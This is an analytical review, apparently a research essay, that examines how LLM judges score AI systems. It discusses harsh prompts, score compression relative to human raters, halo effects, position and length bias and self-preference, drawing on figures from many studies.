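The three gaps were almost identical with the minimal prompt. The detailed prompt reduced the first by two-fifths, nearly doubled the second and nearly tripled the third. On the open-ended tasks, it lowered the score of the version trained on altered answers by 0.98 points, but that of the version trained on clean answers by only 0.21. On MMLU-Pro, it lowered the score of the version trained on clean answers more.

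This was not apparent from the fall in the average score. Across all five versions of the model, the detailed prompt lowered the average by 0.44 points on MMLU-Pro, 0.47 on GPQA and 0.50 on the open-ended tasks.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the penalty for such added features stays stable across the two prompts, which is hard to reconcile with these gaps. Some of the variation may be noise. Another pair of versions was trained on the same 50 answers, clean for one and altered for the other, mixed into 1,000 ordinary examples. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4o scored these two within 0.07 points of each other on every set. With the detailed prompt, it put the version with clean answers ahead by 0.47 on GPQA but behind by 0.15 on the open-ended tasks. Without human scores for the same answers, we can't tell which prompt came closer to the true gaps.

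### An explicitly harsh prompt

An informal trial comes closest to testing a conservative instruction on several dimensions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a blog post on a University of Idaho site, Overton describes four models that classified the sentiment of texts and explained their choices. Another LLM, gpt-oss-120b, rated the explanations for 400 cases on a five-level scale for each of nine criteria, such as fluency, coherence and factuality.

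Overton ran the judge twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with a harsh version that added three lines. The first was "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator." The other two were instructions to respond as a harsh critic and to review the answer for harshness before finishing. The ordinary prompt already called for "very critical" evaluations, so the trial compares a critical judge with an even harsher one.

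Overton reports each system's average on each criterion. Averaging the nine criteria equally gives these overall scores:

| System | Ordinary prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.55 | 4.39 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.55 | 4.30 |
| Command A | 4.53 | 4.39 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.52 | 4.34 |

The harsh prompt lowered all four scores, and the gap between the highest and the lowest grew from 0.03 to 0.10. The systems' scores also moved further apart on eight of the nine criteria. This seems to support Overton's view that harshness helps a judge find differences.

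But most of the increase comes from one coherence score. The judge model was also one of the four systems, and the harsh prompt cut its score from 4.86 to 3.63, while the others lost about half a point or less. Overton calls this an overreaction and leaves open whether other judges would do the same. Among the other three systems, the gap between the highest and lowest overall scores grew only from 0.03 to 0.05.

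Command A had performed best on the sentiment task, and Overton included Gemma 3 as a weak model for comparison. As expected, the harsh prompt widened the gap between them, but only from 0.02 to 0.04 on a five-point scale. The harsh prompt changed almost nothing on relevance, the one criterion on which all four systems had averaged a perfect 5.00 with the ordinary prompt. Only Phi-4's average fell, to 4.99.

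Overton's main evidence that the harsh prompt helped the judge tell systems apart is that its scores were more spread out. The post's statistical tests compare each system's ordinary scores with its harsh ones. They show convincingly that the prompt changed the scores, but they don't test whether it made the judge better at distinguishing the systems. The wider spread may partly be noise, and Overton had no human ratings to rule this out.

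### A strict persona does not guarantee strict scores

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) used LLM judges to score summaries of patients' medical records and compared the scores with ratings from seven physicians. Some judges worked alone and others worked in panels. The researchers gave each agent in a panel a persona as a high, middle or low scorer. The agents discussed a summary, and a coordinating model then decided the scores.

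The best panel consisted entirely of copies of OpenAI's o3-mini. Its agreement with the physicians was 0.768 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same model used alone reached 0.803, or 0.818 when the prompt included five examples.

One case shows how a panel could fail. The physicians gave the organization of a summary a median score of 3, and o3-mini working alone also gave it a 3. In the panel, the agent assigned to score high and the agent assigned to score low both gave it a 5, so the low scorer's role had no visible effect on its score. The coordinating model noted that they agreed and settled on 5.

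The panel's one advantage was that its errors fell more evenly above and below the physicians' scores, whereas o3-mini alone typically matched those scores or exceeded them by a point. The main measure of agreement does not reflect this because, like a correlation, it ignores any constant amount by which a judge scores too high or too low. It also combines summaries written by three models, so it doesn't show how the personas affected the gaps between those models.

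Croxford and colleagues also tried to make two open models more conservative through training. For each summary, the models learned to prefer the physicians' median scores over a copy in which every score was one point higher. This didn't reliably make them stricter. Mixtral 8×22B's median score was one point above the physicians' both before and after this step. Llama 3.1 8B's median score rose from two points below the physicians' to the same level, although the two versions also differed in another training setting.

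Evaluators who tell a judge to be conservative should therefore check that the instruction lowered its scores before using it to explain any results. To do this, they need to score some of the same outputs without the instruction.

### Are naturally harsh models better judges?

Models also differ in severity when they all receive the same prompt. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) compared 25 models as judges of customer-service agents. They generated 1,000 pairs of conversations, instructing the agent so that one conversation in each pair would be better in friendliness, clarity or resolving the customer's problem. After automatic filtering, human annotators agreed with the intended order in about 85% of the pairs they checked.

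Each judge scored the conversations separately, from 0 to 1. A pair counted as correct only if the better conversation received the higher score, so a tie counted as a failure. This directly measures a judge's ability to tell better from worse, at least between individual outputs.

Judges that gave lower scores on average tended to be more accurate, with a fairly strong rank correlation of −0.725 between average score and accuracy. Chang and colleagues suggest that a harsher judge may expect more of the agent and therefore notice subtler differences, while an easily satisfied judge may give good and excellent conversations the same score.

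Ties predicted accuracy even better, with a correlation of −0.946. The table shows five of the 25 judges. Its last column gives the share of untied pairs that each judge put in the right order.

| Judge | Average score | Correct pairs | Tied pairs | Correct when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.324 | 85.1% | 4.1% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.505 | 78.7% | 11.6% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.505 | 67.0% | 20.4% | 84% |
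| Gemma 4 31B | 0.657 | 68.1% | 27.4% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.804 | 36.8% | 56.9% | 85% |

Qwen3-4B, the most lenient judge in the table, was also the least accurate of all 25, mainly because it gave too many identical scores. It scored both conversations the same in more than half of the pairs, and it rarely preferred the worse one. When it did choose, it was right about as often as much better judges, though this comparison somewhat overstates its ability because the pairs on which it tied were probably harder.

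A judge's average score is also an imperfect guide to its accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same average score, but Haiku's accuracy on the pairs was nearly 12 percentage points higher. Together, the judges were less accurate at distinguishing acceptable conversations from good ones (63% correct) than bad ones from acceptable ones (73%).

*OPOR-Bench* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) complicates the idea that a harsher judge shows larger differences between systems. Five models wrote reports on crises such as earthquakes and industrial accidents, using news articles and social media posts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored the reports from 1 to 5 on 15 dimensions with identical instructions. GPT-4o was stricter, averaging 3.62 to DeepSeek-V3's 4.02, and its scores followed those of human experts much more closely.

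Yu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's scores were more spread out, which they took as a sign of better discrimination. Yet its gaps between systems were smaller than DeepSeek-V3's. When the models wrote each report in one go, the gap between the best and worst systems was 0.24 points in GPT-4o's scores and 0.38 in DeepSeek-V3's. When the models wrote section by section, the gaps were 0.14 and 0.23. In both cases, the gap from GPT-4o, the stricter judge, was a little over 60% as large as DeepSeek-V3's.

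Scores can be spread out for reasons unrelated to differences between systems. One of the 15 dimensions was whether the report correctly dated the phases of public reaction to the crisis. GPT-4o gave an average score of 1.25 on this dimension, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, received only 1.28. Scores this low widen the overall distribution, but they are almost useless for telling which system is better because every system is near the bottom of the scale.

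DeepSeek-V3's larger gaps are not necessarily closer to the truth. In the reports written in one go, its gap between the systems was largest on the timeline section. But its scores for the two timeline dimensions correlated only weakly with the experts' scores (0.18 and 0.19), while GPT-4o's correlated strongly (0.80 and 0.75).

In *Agents-as-Peers*, by Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), twelve models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. Models that gave lower scores tended to receive higher ones (correlation −0.685). This links a model's severity to the quality of its own answers. It isn't evidence that harsh judges discriminate better, because it doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes other models' answers. Margalit and colleagues also warn against generalizing from twelve models.

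The design also pushes this correlation below zero, because the scores exclude each model's rating of itself. The strongest model judges a group that lacks the strongest answers, which slightly lowers the average score it gives. A harsh model's low marks don't count toward its own average, so the average score it receives is slightly higher.

The same experiment shows that large differences in severity need not distort a ranking. When Margalit and colleagues corrected for each judge's severity, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.993 with the original, and no system moved by more than one place. Almost every judge had scored every system, so a harsh judge lowered nearly all the scores together.

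### A harsh model and a harsh instruction are different things

The PADMÉ correlation compares different models, which vary in much more than severity. Among the 15 judges whose size is public, total parameters correlated with accuracy at 0.725, as strong as the correlation between average score and accuracy. Larger models may notice more flaws, which would both lower the scores they give and help them rank the conversations correctly. The better judges also used more distinct scores, which reduces ties.

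Telling a weaker judge to be strict may not have the same effect as using a more capable one. Suppose one conversation contains three flaws and another contains one. A capable judge detects all of them, takes off 0.2 for each, and gives the conversations 0.4 and 0.8. A weaker judge detects none and gives both a perfect 1. If its developer tells it to be strict, it may give both 0.6. Its average now equals the capable judge's, but its scores still don't show which conversation is better.

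The instruction could help a judge that detects the flaws but doesn't deduct points for them. If it starts deducting points, its scores fall and the gap between the two conversations' scores widens. GPT-4o's results on open-ended tasks in Gao and colleagues' experiment would fit this explanation, though the detailed prompt also told the judge what to look for.

SLMJury changed the instruction while keeping the model the same, and it provides little evidence that telling a judge to be strict generally helps. The Strict persona improved accuracy by more than a quarter of a point in only one of ten comparisons, and in that case the Lenient persona improved it more. But this result may not apply to quality scores.

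A better test would have one model judge the same pairs of outputs twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a strict one, and count how often it ranks them correctly with each. Chang and colleagues' conversations would be suitable, and creating all 1,000 pairs cost them less than $24.

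## Do LLM judges compress scores without being told to be strict?

LLM judges often compress scores under an ordinary prompt, though not on every task. A conservative instruction is therefore only one possible reason for a small gap between systems, because the same judge might have shown the same gap without it. Some judges that compress scores are far too lenient, so harsh scoring is not a reliable sign of compression.

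To measure compression, researchers need trusted scores for outputs that range from poor to excellent. Much of the evidence therefore comes from student assignments, which people have already graded in large numbers.

### Twelve judges and 977 essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited twelve LLMs from four providers as essay markers, registering the main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The main test used 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. Each judge scored every essay three times using the official rubric, which gives up to 200 points for each of five skills, for a maximum of 1000. The human scores came from websites that correct students' practice essays.

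The twelve judges differed widely in severity. Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human markers on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a range of 219 points. Sonnet 4.6 was also 133 points harsher than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would see almost none of these differences in severity.

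The judges' severity also depended on essay quality. They scored the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points higher than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points lower. The gap between the strongest and weakest fifths was therefore 278 points smaller in the judges' scores than in the human ones. Some of this apparently severe compression would appear even if the judges were perfect.

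### How noisy human scores make a perfect judge look compressed

Suppose two essays are worth 5 points and two are worth 7. A human rater scores one essay in each pair a point too high and the other a point too low, so the first pair gets 4 and 6 and the second gets 6 and 8. The essay with the lowest score, 4, is actually worth 5, and the essay with the highest score, 8, is actually worth 7.

A perfect judge gives those two essays 5 and 7. Next to the human rater, it seems one point too lenient on weak work and one point too harsh on strong work. Regressing its scores on the human scores gives a slope of 0.5, although the slope against the essays' true quality is 1. This is regression to the mean. Extreme scores are partly luck, so scoring the same outputs again will usually give less extreme results.

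A second human rater solves the problem if the two raters' errors are independent. On average, the second rater gives the weakest essay 5 and the strongest 7, as the perfect judge does, so the false difference disappears. A judge that really compresses scores might give 5.5 and 6.5, which would still look too lenient at the bottom and too harsh at the top.

Sunkavalli made this check on 1,400 English essays from four sets. Two trained raters had scored each essay. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater. A negative slope here means the judges were harsher, relative to the second rater, on better essays.

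The audit also included a placebo test, which compared the first rater with the second in the same groups. This comparison involves no LLM, so it shows what disagreement between raters can produce by itself. In the four-essay example, the first rater scores the weakest essay a point lower than the second rater does and the strongest a point higher, which gives a positive slope.

The check still showed compression on two of the four sets. All eleven judges still available had negative slopes on both, while the placebo slopes were positive. The median slope was −0.72 on a scale spanning 5 points for one set and −3.28 on a scale spanning 12 for the other. A third set showed no compression. The fourth, which contained long narrative essays, showed the reverse pattern, with a median slope of +2.04 on a scale spanning 25 points. The judges were also harsher than the human raters on that set, but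 most of them showed a larger difference between weak and strong essays.

The Brazilian essays have only one human score each, so Sunkavalli treats the figures of 62 and 216 points as upper bounds. This part of the audit was also exploratory, unlike the registered test of severity. Other reports of the pattern need the same check. For example, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites a study by Wetzler and colleagues in which the machine marked weaker psychology essays more leniently than instructors did and stronger ones more harshly.

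### How much of an improvement gets through?

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports slopes for individual judges. Part of the study used 258 essays by learners of English. Each judge scored every essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary, for a total of 1,548 scores per judge. The reference score was the rounded average of two trained raters' scores. The judges were three LLMs and Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted score and writes no text.

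The judges' slopes ranged from 0.29, for one way of querying Jev, to 0.44 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because noise in the human scores lowers these slopes, Rao and Callison-Burch also regressed one human rater's scores on the other's. That slope was 0.50, so even a trained human is well below 1 on this measure, though above every judge.

This comparison favors the judges because their reference is the average of two ratings, which is less noisy than the single rating used for the human slope. If the two raters' errors are independent, the reliability of the average is 2 × 0.50/(1 + 0.50), or about 0.67, and a judge that doesn't compress scores should have a slope of about the same size. Dividing the judges' slopes by 0.67 gives true slopes of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, so an improvement of one full level would appear as about half a level.

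These judges were also severe. In the human scores, 36% of the essay traits were at levels 4 and 5, while no judge put more than 4.2% there. Jev's main setting matched the human score exactly in 13.4% of cases. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to all of its scores, the match rate rose to 50.4%, almost the same as the agreement between the two human raters (51.4%).

That correction removes the severity but leaves the slope nearly unchanged, so the judge would still hide much of any improvement.

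### Lenient judges compress scores too

The clearest example of a lenient judge compressing scores comes from a Polish legal exam. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam that qualifies people to decide public procurement disputes. Each model wrote a judgment on the same case. The official examiners and GPT-4o both marked the three judgments out of 100, and GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis.

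| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners' score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The examiners scored GPT-4.1's judgment 29 points higher than the one by Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. GPT-4o scored them 3 points apart, and all three of its scores were within 5 points of each other. If GPT-4o had been stricter and taken 63 points off every score, its average would have matched the examiners' almost exactly, but its scores would still have been within 5 points of each other.

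The examiners gave Bielik's work 1 point out of 20 for the construction of the judgment because it lacked a complete header, proper identification of the parties and signatures. GPT-4o gave it 15, the same score it gave GPT-4.1's work. According to Karp and colleagues, GPT-4o overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the examiners found. Three pieces of work are too few to estimate a slope reliably, but the difference between 29 points and 3 is too large to explain by rounding or a minor difference in taste.

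Reviews of scientific papers are also both more lenient and more compressed when reviewers have help from an LLM. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used vocabulary to estimate which papers and reviews people had written with such help. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, reviewers without LLM help gave an average rating of 5.12 to papers written without it and 4.15 to LLM-assisted papers, a gap of 0.97. Reviewers with LLM help gave 5.37 and 4.78, a gap of 0.59.

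After controlling for paper quality, Sharma and colleagues concluded that this apparent favoritism toward LLM-written text arose because LLM-assisted reviewers were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers were more often weak. When LLMs generated the whole review, the ratings were so compressed that they failed to distinguish good papers from bad ones.

A judge can also be strict without compressing scores. In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025), two LLMs gave most students lower homework grades than the human grader did, but they also spread the grades out more, with regression slopes greater than one. Noise in the human grades can't explain these slopes, because it would tend to lower them. The judges in Sunkavalli's audit were also strict on long narrative essays while spreading the scores out more than people did.

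### When a judge rarely gives the lowest score

Two judges can also disagree about the size of the gap between systems because one of them rarely gives a particular score. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them, and scores replies that maintain boundaries as 0. The main judge's scores averaged 0.600. A second judge rarely gave a 0, and its scores averaged 1.259. The two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically (correlation 0.98), but the ratio of the highest chatbot score to the lowest was 7.1 with the main judge and only 2.4 with the second.

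The ratio alone doesn't prove that the second judge compressed the scores, because adding the same amount to both chatbots' scores would also lower it. The control conversations, which provide a baseline for each chatbot, give better evidence because a constant offset would not change the difference between the average score over all turns and the control average. The average over all turns was 0.311 higher than the control average with the main judge, but only 0.052 higher with the second.

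With the second judge, the difference between the test and control conversations became negative for two Claude models, which had the lowest baselines. This is probably because the second judge applied one clause of the rubric more widely than intended. *CoMPASS* therefore treats only the ranking of the chatbots as its substantive finding, and the sizes of the effects as specific to the main judge.

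*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs avoided both ends of a clinical scale. In the clock drawing test, a screening test for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers had four LLMs score 597 drawings, about 100 for each human score.

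GPT-5, the most accurate of the four, gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5. Its average scores for the two groups were at most 3.3 points apart, compared with 5 points in the human scores. Zhang and colleagues call this a central tendency effect and found the same pattern in 386 drawings from Thailand.

Some of this compression is unavoidable. No judge can score a drawing above 5 or below 0, so every mistake on the best and worst drawings moves the score toward the middle. The researchers selected the drawings by their human scores, so regression to the mean also applies.

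The researchers trained an image model on drawings scored by people. It is a useful comparison for GPT-5 because it was subject to the same limits and noisy scores. Of GPT-5's scores, 34.0% were errors toward the center, compared with 25.6% for the trained model. GPT-5's slope was only 0.049 lower (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096). Most of the apparent compression is therefore probably not specific to LLMs.

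### Widely spread scores can still hide a gap

The slope of a judge's scores on human scores depends on two things:

slope = correlation × (spread of the judge's scores / spread of the human scores)

Spread here means the standard deviation. A judge that uses the whole scale can still have a slope near zero if it gives high scores to the wrong outputs.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports score compression in the marking of physics essays. Five LLMs marked 55 scripts of five essays each. Without marking guidance, their marks were harsher and more widely spread than the human marks, and their ranking of the scripts barely agreed with the human ranking. When the researchers added example essays with their marks, the LLMs' average moved close to the human average and their spread became smaller than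 the human spread, but the rankings still barely agreed.

The same models did much better on 1,400 scientific plots made with code. Their rank correlation with the human markers was above 0.83, and their scores rose almost linearly with the human ones. Compression therefore depends on the task as well as the model. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), Jev gave 59% of humorous texts a score in the middle fifth of the scale, where only 20% of the average human scores fell, and its slope was 0.20. But when it scored relevance, its scores were more widely spread than the human ones.

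Counting how many different scores a judge uses, like measuring their spread, doesn't show whether the judge gives the right scores. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) calculates an "effective number" of labels, which is 5 if a judge uses five labels equally often and close to 1 if it gives nearly everything the same label. Comparing a judge's effective number with that of human labels can show that the judge neglects part of the scale, but a judge could match the human number exactly and still assign labels at random.

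### Why do judges compress scores?

One proposed cause is that judges hedge when they are uncertain. Suppose the quality of outputs has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's impression of each output has an independent error with the same standard deviation. The judge would minimize its squared errors by scoring each output halfway between its impression and the average quality. These scores would be closer to the truth, on average, than its raw impressions, but they would have a slope of 0.5 against true quality, so they would show only half of the gap between two systems.

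The clock study offers some support for this explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 thirty example drawings, five for each score, which should have made it less uncertain about what each score means. The share of the best drawings that received a 5 rose from 22% to 52%. But the share of the worst drawings that received a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%, so the examples did not remove the compression.

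Caution about medical judgments doesn't explain the pattern either. When the researchers removed the clinical language from the prompt, only 5% of the best drawings received a 5.

Hedging is a poor explanation for the scores on the learners' essays. A judge that hedges toward the middle of a five-point scale should give many 3s and few 1s. Jev most often gave a 2 to essays that deserved a 3, 4 or 5. Each judge gave a score of 1 between 30 and 376 times, while there was only one such score in the human reference. Jev's errors were no smaller when it reported more confidence, although its stated confidence may be a poor guide to its uncertainty on these essays.

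Models may also learn a norm for typical scores during training. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), changing the order of the rubric or the score labels had some effect, but most judges kept roughly the same distribution of scores, as one would expect if the preference were part of the model. The prompt still matters. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) found that judges' scores are also sensitive to the numerical range they are given. In *MAGIC* (2025), Gemma 3 12B kept its scores for essay traits close to the average, while human raters used the full range.

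Zhang and colleagues suggest that such norms come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to produce answers people prefer. People often avoid extreme ratings, so a model could learn the same habit. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not compare models before and after this training.

Judges may also apply a different standard from the human raters. The raters of the learners' essays had trained on essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, while the judges read only a rubric whose top level was "native-like facility". Rao and Callison-Burch suggest this could explain why the judges were so severe.

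Their data suggest that a clearer rubric might reduce severity more than it reduces compression. The cohesion levels describe features a reader can look for, such as transitional phrases, while the grammar levels differ mainly in words like "many" and "some". The judges scored cohesion 0.5 to 0.6 levels too low and grammar 1.0 to 2.0 levels too low, but their average slope was about 0.34 on both traits. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two traits and they differ in many other ways.

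The simplest explanation is that some judges can't tell the outputs apart. The physics essays are the best evidence for this, because the judges' ranking hardly agreed with the human one even when the judges' scores were widely spread. But this evidence is limited, because no judge can agree closely with the human marks if people disagree about which essays are better.

GPT-5's scores for the clock drawings also suggest that it has trouble telling the best drawings from slightly worse ones. It gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4 and to only 22 of those that people had scored 5. This fits better with a judge that can't distinguish a 4 from a 5, or with human scores that don't separate them reliably, than with Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that GPT-5 can give the top score but holds it back when a drawing deserves it. A judge that recognized the best drawings but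 was reluctant to give a 5 should still have given more 5s to those drawings than to slightly worse ones.

At the bottom of the scale, reluctance to give a 0 is a better explanation. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 of the worst drawings and to only 2 of the drawings that people had scored 1. It could clearly tell many of these drawings apart, but its standard for a 0 was too demanding.

Weak discrimination can't be the whole explanation for the compressed scores on the learners' essays either, because Jev ranked those essays about as well as a trained person. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.481 with the average of the two human raters, and the two raters' rankings had a correlation of 0.483 with each other. The comparison favors Jev because an average is less noisy than a single rating.

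### Halo compresses differences between dimensions

When a judge scores several dimensions, its overall impression of an output can also influence every sub-score. This tendency, called halo, can make the output's strengths and weaknesses look more alike than they are. For example, a report that deserves 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity may get 8 and 6. The average is still 7, so halo doesn't necessarily change the overall score. But if a new system improves only in accuracy, the judge's scores may understate that gain and show a gain in clarity that didn't happen.

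Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remains between sub-scores after a statistical model accounts for essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty. On the Brazilian essays, halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The registered comparison with human raters suggested that judges had at least as much halo as people, but the two groups scored different essays on different criteria.

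The result reversed when the judges scored the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters. On one set, the judges' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because these figures depend heavily on how the statistical model is fitted, and because the second comparison was not in the registered plan.

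Halo fell when judges scored each skill in a separate call instead of scoring all five in one reply. In a test on 125 essays, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. Separate calls cost more, but they give a developer a better chance of seeing which skill improved.

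## Which other judge biases distort comparisons between systems?

A bias that affects two systems equally cancels when they are compared, but one that affects them unequally can reverse their order.

Suppose an old system's outputs deserve an average of 7.0 and a new system's deserve 7.3. A judge that takes one point off everything gives them 6.0 and 6.3. If it takes another half point off the new system's outputs, perhaps because their layout is unfamiliar, the scores become 6.0 and 5.8, and the old system ranks higher even though its outputs are worse.

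In the equation for a judge's score, each system then has its own offset. The expected gap is b·Δ plus the new system's offset minus the old one's. Here, that is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Score compression makes a reversal easier because it shrinks the effect of the real improvement on the scores, but not necessarily the difference between the offsets. With a slope of 0.4, the improvement contributes only 0.12, so a judge that is 0.15 points harsher on the new system ranks the two systems in the wrong order.

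### Judges that reversed the experts' ranking

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, found reversals of this kind in simulated counseling sessions where an LLM played the client. GPT-4-turbo played the counselor, in some sessions with only a minimal instruction and in others with a structured prompt that, for example, required two reflections on the client's words before each question.

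Fifteen counseling experts and four LLM judges rated the sessions from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for four skills: empathy, partnership, handling the client's arguments for change, and handling the client's arguments against it. The table shows the overall ratings and the gap in the average of the four skills. A positive gap means the structured prompt scored higher.

| Rater | Overall, minimal prompt | Overall, structured prompt | Gap in overall rating | Gap in average of four skills |
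|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | −0.47 | +1.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | −0.06 | +0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | +0.20 | +1.61 |

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 clearly preferred the counselor that the experts considered worse. All four judges were lenient, but not equally toward both counselors. GPT-5.5's overall ratings were 2.22 points above the experts' for the counselor with the minimal prompt and 0.92 above for the one with the structured prompt. As a result, GPT-5.5 rated the structured-prompt counselor 0.47 points lower than the other, while the experts rated it 0.83 points higher.

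The judges scored each of the four skills in a separate call, and when those scores were averaged, every judge agreed with the experts about which counselor was better. A developer who asked only for an overall rating could have reached the opposite conclusion from one who averaged the skills. In their written reasons, the judges often rewarded a respectful tone, orderly structure and quick planning even when the counseling lacked emotional depth, which may have helped the minimal prompt in the overall ratings.

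The test had only six sessions per counselor, and individual experts often disagreed. But the experts' preference for the structured prompt held up in several analyses, and the judges' errors varied significantly between counselors on every outcome except empathy.

### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor the answer in a particular position when comparing two. It was among the first biases researchers found. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Zheng and colleagues reported it in 2023, along with biases toward longer answers and toward the judge's own answers.

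The size of position bias now varies widely between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

The direction of position bias can also change from one test to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a set of summaries, the same model's verdict depended on the order in 329 cases, and it favored the second position in 273 of them and the first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second position in 794 of its 908 order-dependent cases and the first in one.

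Position bias hurts one system only if that system's answers appear in the worse position more often. Judging each pair in both orders solves this problem, but it doesn't recover all of the information lost to the bias, so the measured difference between the systems is still too small. Suppose a judge picks the second answer in 40% of pairs regardless of quality, and prefers the new system in 60% of the remaining pairs. The new system wins 76% of comparisons when its answer is second and 36% when it is first. The average is 56%, so the new system's lead over an even split shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.

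The loss is greatest for closely matched systems. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often a judge's two verdicts on a pair of answers, one for each order, were inconsistent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 7% when the answers came from models of very different ability and 25% when one model wrote them all. For GPT-5-Chat, it rose from 14% to 44%. Some of this inconsistency is random noise. The rate for people also rose, from 15% to 33%, though a different person judged each order.

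### Length bias

A judge with length bias gives longer answers more credit than their content deserves. The bias cancels out when both systems write about the same amount. But a new version may write much more than the old one. For example, the answers of the model trained on a medical rubric became four times as long.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found this bias in three of the four judges it tested, but not in the fourth, Skywork. It also warns that choosing a judge by its accuracy or correlation with human preferences can hide such differences between judges.

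Longer answers are sometimes better, so a correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias. A cleaner test is to add words without adding content. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an LLM insert a few explanatory or transitional phrases into answers. Llama 3.1 8B's scores rose by an average of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. This increase is small but comparable to many of the gaps between closely matched systems.

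### Self-preference

A judge with self-preference overrates its own outputs, and often those of related models. The bias should mostly cancel out when a developer compares two versions of the same model, but it is more serious when a model judges its own work against a competitor's.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The judges favored their whole model family by about the same amount. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding the names offers very little protection.

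Some models seem to score their own work more harshly than other judges do. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models explain what makes merchants risky for a payment network, then score the explanations, including their own, out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 0.77 points above the average from the other judges, and Grok 4 scored its own 0.71 above. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored theirs 0.33 and 0.31 below. Hiding the models' names reduced these differences by about a quarter on average but reversed none of them.

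These figures combine self-preference with general severity. Claude also scored GPT-5.1's explanations 0.33 points below the other judges' average, about the same gap as for its own, so this severity cancels when Claude compares the two. GPT-5.1's low score for its own work was realistic, within 0.01 points of the average from 26 payments experts.

A better measure compares how two judges score systems related to one of them and how they score unrelated systems. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used this method on customer-service agents. On a seven-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the difference was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. The choice of judge therefore matters when a Claude agent is compared with another company's, but the result doesn't show how much of the 0.75 points comes from Opus favoring Claude and how much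 from GPT-5.5 undervaluing it.

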